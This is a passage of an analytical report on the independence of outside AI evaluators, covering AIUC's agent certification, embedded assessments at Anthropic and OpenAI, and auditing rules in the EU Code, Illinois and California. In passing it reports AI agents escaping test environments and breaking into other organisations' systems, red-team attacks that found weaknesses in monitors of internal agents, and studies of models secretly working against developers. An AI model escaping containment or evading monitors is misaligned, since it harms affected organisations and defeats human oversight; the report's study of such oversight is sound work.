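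The claim that AIUC bears losses on certified agents is therefore only partly true. AIUC can lose future income when an insured agent causes losses, but another company supplies the money for claims. Kvist added that after large losses, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. This is a real incentive to test carefully, and the credit rating agencies had nothing quite like it, but it has several gaps.

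The most important gap is that insurance is optional. If the software company buys a certificate for the refund agent but no policy, AIUC collects its fee and loses no money directly when the agent pays out wrongly. Its reputation might suffer, but the rating agencies faced that risk too.

Companies may also never report small losses to the insurer. Dattani said that AI failures typically cost smaller companies thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and that many companies absorb such losses. A shop that loses $180 at a time to needless refunds might not notice the pattern, let alone make a claim. The insurance would then look profitable even if the tests had missed the fault.

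Insurers also need accurate pricing more than strict certificates, because they can profit from a risky agent by charging a higher premium. AIUC could in principle give the insurer an accurate estimate of the risk and still certify the agent on easy terms. According to the profile of AIUC, riskier systems must be fixed before they can be insured, which would limit this problem for insured agents but not for uninsured ones.

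Finally, the founders' argument is about how AIUC earns its money. It gives no reason to expect an auditor who competes for the developer's business to become stricter.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the AI law think tank LawAI, argues that the law should require developers of the most advanced AI to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then stake their own capital on their risk assessments. Compulsory insurance would close the largest gap in AIUC's argument, which is that a developer can buy the certificate without the insurance. It would help less with small losses that nobody claims.

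### How independent the tests are

AIUC does best on technical independence. Its staff did not write the refund agent, and they bring their own attacks, drawn from a database of real incidents and published research. But when AIUC has helped a small company build its safeguards, it is partly testing its own work, which both NIST and IEEE 1012 rule out. AIUC could reduce this problem by sending a different team to run the tests, but AIUC would still have an interest in both jobs.

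Managerial independence is mixed. AIUC chooses the attacks, and the auditor sends its report to AIUC without needing the developer's approval. But the developer decides which product to certify, writes the list of risks and chooses the auditor. The consequences of failing a quarterly test are also unclear, since Mindgard found no published procedure for such failures. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

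Financial independence is the weakest of the three. The developer pays AIUC every year and can decline to renew. Kvist agreed with Labenz's estimate that the price starts at five figures and can reach six. FedRAMP's assessors also depend on their clients, but they answer to a government programme. AIUC answers to its insurer for losses on insured agents, but no comparable body supervises its work on uninsured agents.

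The price also affects how hard AIUC looks for faults. Labenz asked how it decides when to stop testing, given that persistent attackers had broken nearly every defence in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Kvist replied that AIUC runs a few rounds in each audit and that when to stop is a judgement call that depends partly on how much assurance customers will pay for. Every tester has a limited budget, but a developer who wants a certificate more than a list of faults has little reason to pay for extra rounds, and some defences have failed only after hundreds of rounds.

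AIUC could fix much of this without rewriting D004. The insurer could choose and pay a separate firm to attack the agent, while AIUC kept writing the standard and helping developers meet it. The tester would then depend on a company that loses money when the tester misses a fault. This would work only for agents that the insurer covers.

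## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AIUC tests agents that software companies sell to other businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also use agents internally to write code, carry out experiments and test new models. These internal agents can have far wider tool access than the refund agent. Some can reach the company's training systems or the files that make up an unreleased model, and they may have fewer safeguards than the public products. Outsiders who test a model over the internet can't see what these agents have access to or which safeguards apply to them.

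In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this an embedded assessment if the evaluators have access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Several of the arrangements the companies announced between September and November do not meet this definition.

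### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors the company's internal agents. This software reads records of what the agents do and flags harmful actions for review. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR thought would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues say Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public report describes no procedure for cases where the company refuses to act.

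Nobody ran the same test without inside access, so the visit cannot show how much the access helped. The attacks on MELON are better evidence, because they succeeded more often once the attackers had the code.

The second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, to investigate the agents' behavior. Two METR staff members and one other researcher planned to spend two days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The extra visits let them clear up questions and correct limitations in earlier drafts of their report.

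The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They could ask staff how OpenAI had put the data together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first was too limited. But they could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

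Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 of paid model access. They warned in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Extra time on site might therefore have improved the findings more than extra data.

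METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, according to CNBC (2026). The investigators could always publish an agreed description of the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Their report explained how much the redactions mattered, so readers could judge how limited the investigation was.

METR and Redwood have since run a test at OpenAI like the one at Anthropic. METR's *Updates* reports that one employee from each organisation spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and again found new weaknesses. METR announced this on 22 October 2026.

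### The evaluators' minimum conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators a continuing place inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised them "employee-like access" too. Neither promise settled who would pay the evaluators or who would decide what they published.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for organisations that do this work, has set out minimum conditions for a credible embedded assessment. The evaluator should:

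- keep full editorial control of its report;
- disclose its conflicts of interest and manage them;
- have no significant commercial ties to the company it assesses;
- accept no payment or other reward that depends on the outcome.

Editorial control is part of what IEEE 1012 calls managerial independence, and the other conditions mostly protect financial independence. A company can still remove secrets when evaluators have editorial control. Charnock and colleagues, who adopt the same conditions, would let the company correct errors and redact narrowly defined sensitive material, but not remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

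The conditions still allow a company to choose its evaluator and pay a flat fee. The fee does not depend on the findings, but the company can hire someone else next time if it dislikes them, as the factories in Gujarat could. Charnock and colleagues recognise that evaluators who hope for more work may soften their findings. They suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed, as some senior US bank examiners must do for a year. Rotation is difficult, though, because few people are qualified and each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

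The Forum's members also have an interest in these rules. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, a non-profit that OpenAI later chose as an assessor. A ban on commercial ties would exclude large consultancies that might otherwise compete for the same work. The rule is still sensible, as Anthropic's first appointment shows.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

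Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner under a deal they announced in December 2025. The two companies run a joint business group, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to large businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) pointed out that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention this possible conflict of interest. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which would rule out Accenture.

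Anthropic also pays for Accenture's evaluation work. It said that the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long term the money should come from a pooled fund or from government. That is a reasonable defence of paying for the work, but it doesn't justify choosing Accenture. If Faculty's staff found that Anthropic's agents misuse their tools, they would be criticising a product that their employer, Accenture, helps to sell. They would have this conflict of interest even if they were skilled and honest and Accenture kept them apart from its sales staff.

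Accenture's appointment has also changed since September, when NPR described the firm's evaluators as having employee-like access. A month later, Anthropic said that every evaluator except METR was at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### METR's place at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

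These terms followed a disagreement. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. The day before the announcement, METR published a proposal calling for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

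METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Like an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, is at the first level. An evaluator at that level does not meet the Forum's condition on editorial control, so a claim that outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's work means little unless it includes the level of access.

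UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, and that it compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process refined over decades, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. More staff would help with that, but Anthropic chose METR and could have chosen nobody, whereas US law gives examiners the right to enter a bank and the bank does not choose them.

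Since the announcement, METR has published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One, from 20 October, covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The other, from 5 November, covers the risks of automating AI research. In both, METR examined Anthropic's own account of its risks, which is closer to auditing documents than to attacking an agent's tools. METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

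### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

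OpenAI disputed this account. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with assessors, and that working closely with independent safety organisations was a core part of its safety work.

The two accounts could describe the same conduct. An employee who tells an evaluator about a flaw in a test may also be disclosing confidential information, and a company has good reason to control who receives it. Without knowing what the employees shared and whether OpenAI had approved similar conversations before, an outsider cannot tell whether the company punished a leak or discouraged scrutiny.

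The effect on other staff may matter more for testing than the answer to that question. Charnock and colleagues, writing before the dismissals became public, warned that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions where evaluators cannot see them. The people who run an agent often know about undocumented exceptions, such as a temporary permission that nobody removed. If they think mentioning one could get them fired, even an evaluator working inside the company may never hear about it.

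### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its contracts on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). The announcement includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published its priorities for such work in September, including time for a company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

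OpenAI says the assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can check.

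The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and if other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from careless or mistaken remarks, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of awkward ones. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a remark, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

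METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement on another test of monitoring.

Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment, but only with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Refusing such an offer shows some independence,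 but an assessment written mainly for the developer still does little for anyone outside the company.

Critics said these terms did not amount to the access Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

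The critics are right about the promise, since employees do not need permission to talk to one another. But the contracts may still produce useful findings. Apollo's four months are far longer than the six days METR and Redwood had in the summer, and evaluators can answer a narrow question thoroughly. Mowshowitz similarly welcomed the choice of assessors but said OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge.

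### Permissions that few outsiders have examined

Most of this work concerns what models tend to do and whether monitoring would catch it, rather than what their tools allow them to do. A monitor that checks the refund agent's log may detect an improper payment after the money has gone, whereas a limit at the payment provider blocks the payment.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine internal agents' permissions as well. They list five kinds of evidence, which would also be useful for the refund agent:

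| Evidence | What it could show at an AI company | What it could show about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | Which tools and websites an agent can use | Whether an agent that only answers questions can also pay refunds |
| Records of system access | Which infrastructure and data it can actually reach | Whether its account can read every customer's address |
| Control of computing power | Whether it could obtain computing power that nobody granted | Whether it could run extra programs on the shop's cloud account |
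| Rules that software applies to each action | Which actions the software allows, blocks or holds for approval | Whether a refund without a return scan goes through |
| Records of permission changes | Who requests, approves and reviews wider access | Who raised the limit from $200 to $2,000 |

Evaluators would also test the barriers around an agent directly. They could instruct a capable model to try to leave its restricted environment, then check whether anyone noticed. This covers both the written rules and their enforcement, because an agent's settings may forbid it to use a system that its credentials still let it access.

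Charnock and colleagues knew of no attempt at an embedded assessment of these controls, and said it was unclear how one would work in practice. METR's summary of the March test mentions "security systems" as well as monitoring, so that test may have assessed some of these controls. The investigation at OpenAI could not have done so, because the evaluators had no direct access to the infrastructure data.

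The tasks that OpenAI announced in November concern training, alignment tests, monitoring and model behaviour, and none is described as a review of permissions. METR's access at Anthropic looks more promising, since the company's own risk assessors would presumably need to know what its agents can reach. Companies have reason to be cautious, because a list of their agents' permissions would also help an attacker. On-site work reduces that risk because evaluators can examine the settings on company computers without taking a copy away.

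### Access that depends on the company

The terms of the main engagements show how much the companies still control:

| Engagement | Time and people | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Three people, six days | Transcripts and messages; no use of the model involved | OpenAI could redact almost anything not already public |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, continuing | Similar to the company's risk assessors | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
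| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, data and staff | Redactions of confidential material; limits on using what staff say |

Inside access lets evaluators compare a company's claims with the systems it runs. They can follow up a surprising result the same day and return later to check a fix. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months, because companies keep changing their internal agents' tools and permissions, which can make a review outdated within months.

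Continuous work also brings evaluators closer to the people they assess, which is the danger Arthur and Nance stressed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who remain outside the company should periodically review the embedded team's findings. METR could use its own staff for these reviews. They would help counter the effects of familiarity, but would help less with the fear of losing access, which the whole organisation would share.

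METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying the full cost. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied access and tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of a model. The cost of the analysis at OpenAI suggests how valuable such help can be.

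Money is less of a problem for METR than for AIUC, whose customers pay for its tests. METR has no paying clients, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But donors cannot give it access to Anthropic, and an evaluator that specialises in working inside companies would have little to do if every company refused it.

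Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and they can use it without threatening anyone. SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five working days and received four, although the Forum's standard for evaluations says that at least 20 are often necessary. When assessments are voluntary, a company can also delay them until it expects good results.

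A contract can limit this. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators receive whatever they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse, and that serious unresolved findings go to the board. The contract should also protect evaluators from legal action over work within the agreed scope. These terms would stop a company from quietly narrowing a test halfway through, though it could still decline to renew the contract. A public list of refused requests would show readers what the evaluators could not examine.

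The pooled fund that Anthropic favours would solve only part of the problem. It could pay METR, Apollo or a less familiar firm to examine an AI company's agents, but the company could still refuse to give the evaluators access. The factories in the Gujarat trial, by contrast, had to accept the auditor they were assigned.

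## What AI laws and evaluation standards require of an outside evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The European Union's recent code of practice for advanced AI models commits the companies that sign it to outside evaluations, and a recent Illinois law will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. California has passed rules for auditors but does not require any AI company to hire one.

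These texts cover two jobs, compliance audits and adversarial tests. Suppose the refund agent's developer publishes a policy promising to attack the agent before each release. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer kept that promise, mainly by reading records and questioning staff. The developer could pass this audit even if the agent fails an adversarial test, because a policy can promise attacks without promising that the agent will resist them.

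### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models (models "with systemic risk"). Article 55 requires these companies to carry out and document adversarial testing, but does not require the testers to be outsiders. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a detailed way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

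According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text. The chapter would not normally apply to a software company that builds a refund agent on someone else's model.

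The main rule, in Appendix 3.5, requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" of each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. This requirement is part of the full risk assessment that a company must complete before it puts a model on the EU market and repeat after certain later changes. A company may therefore have used the model internally for months before an outsider tests it. The Code also requires lighter checks throughout a model's life, but the company can do those alone.

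The glossary defines an independent external evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company or its affiliates. The evaluator must also be free to reach its own conclusions without the company's control, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom. This covers financial independence and part of managerial independence. The definition protects evaluators' conclusions more clearly than their choice of what to test. It is also unclear whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. A firm that earned half its income from one AI company would surely not qualify as independent, but a single modest fee probably would not disqualify an evaluator.

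To be adequately qualified, evaluators need expertise in the risk they are examining and experience in testing models. They must also have proper information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The Code suggests a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work as signs of expertise, but requires none of them.

The company must give outsiders adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, this can include the system prompt, the model's written reasoning and a version of the model with few or no safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. SecureBio had far less time than that to evaluate OpenAI's Astra and would have had a good argument for more. The company also must not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission,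 which makes it harder to train a model to recognise the tests.

### When a company can go without outsiders

A company can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, and it must have no reasonable grounds to think that the risk has materially increased. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.

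The company makes this comparison itself but must justify the result to the EU's AI Office, which receives its reports. An outside evaluator may never have tested the earlier model either. Any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the comparison, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

New tools are a difficult case for this exemption. Suppose a company updates a model so that it can operate other software but is otherwise no more capable. Its benchmark scores might not change if the benchmarks do not use those tools. The company should still lose the exemption if the tools open a new route to a serious cyberattack, but it would have to notice that route first. An outside tester might have noticed it, but the exemption means the company does not have to use one.

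The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The company must start its search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It can still release the model, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code sets no minimum fee for evaluators and does not say whether they may publish their findings. A company could therefore advertise for evaluators for 20 days on terms that no independent one would accept. But the Code tells signatories to read its provisions in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so the AI Office could object to a search that seemed designed to fail.

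The protection for publishing is in Measure 3.5, which covers models already on the market. Unless the similar-model exemption applies, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. Companies can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. These terms are better than those for Anthropic's lowest level of access, where evaluators can publish only with the company's approval, but they apply only after the model's release.

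### How far the Code reaches into an agent's tools

The Code's safety chapter applies to models, and its introduction says the chapter is not relevant to AI systems as such. But a model's effects depend on the software around it, so the Code requires evaluations to match the expected conditions of use. It mentions "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Scaffolding is the software that lets a model work as an agent. An evaluator would not meet this requirement by testing a model in a bare chat window when the company planned to give it email and code execution.

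Evaluations must also examine how well the company's safeguards withstand attack, and the more the decision to release the model depends on those safeguards, the deeper the examination must be. If the company argued that a model could not start a cyberattack because its tools required human approval, evaluators would have to try to get around the approval step. The Code therefore comes close to requiring outsiders to attack an agent's tools, but it does not require this in every case, because red teaming is only one of the methods it lists and a company's argument may rest on something other than limits on the agent's tools.

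Its list of risks is also narrow. Companies must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks, but these must significantly affect the EU market. An agent that wrongly refunds a coat poses none of these risks, but the same tendency to ignore rules could be useful evidence about loss of control in a model with access to a company's own computers.

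For those internal computers, the Code's security rules are more relevant than Appendix 3.5. They list AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled staff, and call for barriers that stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. But they require independent outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the company is the first to judge. They also call for frequent red teaming of network and physical access, but don't require outsiders to do it. A company with a strong security team could therefore do all the adversarial testing of its agents' permissions itself.

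### The yearly audit in Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The act requires an audit of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with less revenue is exempt, even if its model is equally powerful.

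The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Each year the company must hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Under that section, the company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess those risks and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

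The auditor must be competent and have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The company can pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The act also bars an auditor if either the auditor or the company "has a financial interest in the other party".

The Illinois General Assembly did not define that phrase. An auditor that owned shares in the AI company would plainly break the rule. It is less clear whether a firm that sells the company's products, as Accenture does for Anthropic, would also break it. The act contains no requirement to change auditors, no waiting period for former employees and no explicit ban on auditors reviewing safeguards they helped design. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the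 usual system.

Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The act does not mention an account on which auditors could run the model or attack its tools. It does require a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls. An auditor might argue that this can't be done properly without such an account, but a company could reply that records are enough.

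The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and describe the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security and legally protected information, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Readers will therefore know that material was removed, but they may not learn enough to judge how much it matters.

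The value of the audit depends heavily on what the company has promised. The act requires the company to address outside assessment but lets it choose what to commit to. If the company commits in its framework to having outsiders attack the permissions of its internal agents every three months, the auditor can check whether they did. A commitment only to consult third parties where useful might be met with a few telephone calls.

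SB 315 also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The definition includes harm from a model that evades its developer's control or commits what would be theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight. An agent that paid out thousands of false refunds might meet the theft criterion but fall far below the financial threshold.

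Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

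A company could also follow a federal law instead of the Illinois act if the state accepted that law as equivalent. The federal law would have to require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a law that required only reporting would not qualify.

### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates an official status for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models and systems. By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for this status and procedures for suspending or removing it. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary, and the law contains an explicit provision that no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

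Under the law's text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The wording closely resembles the EU Code's but leaves out financial dependence, which SB 813 covers separately. An organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates if the payment does not depend on the results, and it must ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. Each year, it must also report to the state any changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

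This is a weaker safeguard than the EU's, because a verifier that depended on one client could argue that it had managed the conflict. But California will have an agency that can refuse or withdraw an organisation's status, whereas under the Code the company first decides whether its own evaluator is independent. Applicants must tell the agency which methods they propose to use, so firms that attack agents' tools and firms that mainly read policies could both apply.

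One practical reason for a company to hire a verifier voluntarily is that a court can treat an audit under a state-identified standard as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. An audit that did not test the refund tool would presumably help the developer little in a dispute about improper refunds, though the law does not specify this.

AB 1405 is stricter but covers only some audits. From January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. That would probably include checking whether the shop's agent protects customers' addresses as a state privacy law requires, but not a penetration test to see whether the agent wastes the shop's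 money.

Registered auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee alone does not count as such a tie. Auditors also may not audit anything they materially designed, built or operated for the client. If its work counted as a covered audit, this rule would affect a company like AIUC, which sometimes helps small developers build safeguards and then tests them.

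Anyone who worked for the client and had an important role there in what is being audited must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors cannot seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. Earlier versions of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. Dropping that rule was a mistake, because an auditor who hopes for a job next month has much the same reason to be lenient as one already negotiating for one.

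The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence and access the auditor was given. If a developer refused to supply a test copy of the refund agent, the client would at least have a written record of the refusal. Under the law, the report goes to the client, who does not have to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards on independence and reporting instead of the law's.

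### Which texts require an attack on the tools

| Text | Must a company use an outsider? | Rule on money | Must the outsider attack an agent's tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Yes, for signatories with the most advanced models, with two exceptions | No financial dependence | Sometimes, if the tools or their safeguards matter to a systemic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No financial interest on either side; pay cannot depend on results | No |
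| California SB 813 | No | Market-rate pay allowed; pay cannot depend on results | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | No tie likely to impair independence; reasonable fee allowed | No |

Only the EU Code, which is voluntary, can require outside testing of what a model does with its tools. If a company sells refund agents to shops, none of the four requires it to have outsiders attack the refund tool. DORA could still require a financial firm in the EU to have its agent penetration-tested, and a developer that wants an AIUC-1 certificate needs the quarterly tests of tool calls.

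On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. An external auditor who checks internal controls may also do no more than the Illinois auditor, who can complete an audit without testing how the model responds to malicious emails.

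### Attempts to define a credible evaluator

Evaluators have tried to fill some of these gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, which set the conditions for embedded assessments, also has a general standard for outside evaluations. The standard, AEF-1, sets minimum terms for independence, access and disclosure. Evaluators can cite it when a company offers them too little time, but the company can still look for an evaluator who does not follow it.

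Even a fully independent evaluator can conclude only what the evidence supports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's word.

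An auditor near the bottom of the scale could tell the shop that the refund agent resisted certain attacks during a two-week test, but could not rule out that the developer had supplied a safer copy than the one it sells. To rule that out, the auditor would need to check the live system independently and keep checking as it changed. The Illinois audit could also end up near the bottom, since the auditor visits once a year and may work mostly from the company's records.

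The scale measures the auditor's confidence, not what the audit covers. An auditor could be almost certain that a company followed its framework and still know nothing about whether its agents misuse their tools. A buyer would need to ask what the audit covered as well as how confident the auditor was.

AI companies and governments disagree about how often outside assessment is necessary. The Frontier Model Forum gives internal teams the main role and says companies should use outside assessment where appropriate. The international network of government AI institutes emphasizes outside assessment more, but its guidance is not binding.

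The Forum's phrase "where appropriate" lets the company decide when it needs outside scrutiny, but a team that has overlooked a weakness will not know that it lacks the expertise to find that weakness. The EU Code is better because it makes outside evaluation the default and requires the company to justify an exception.

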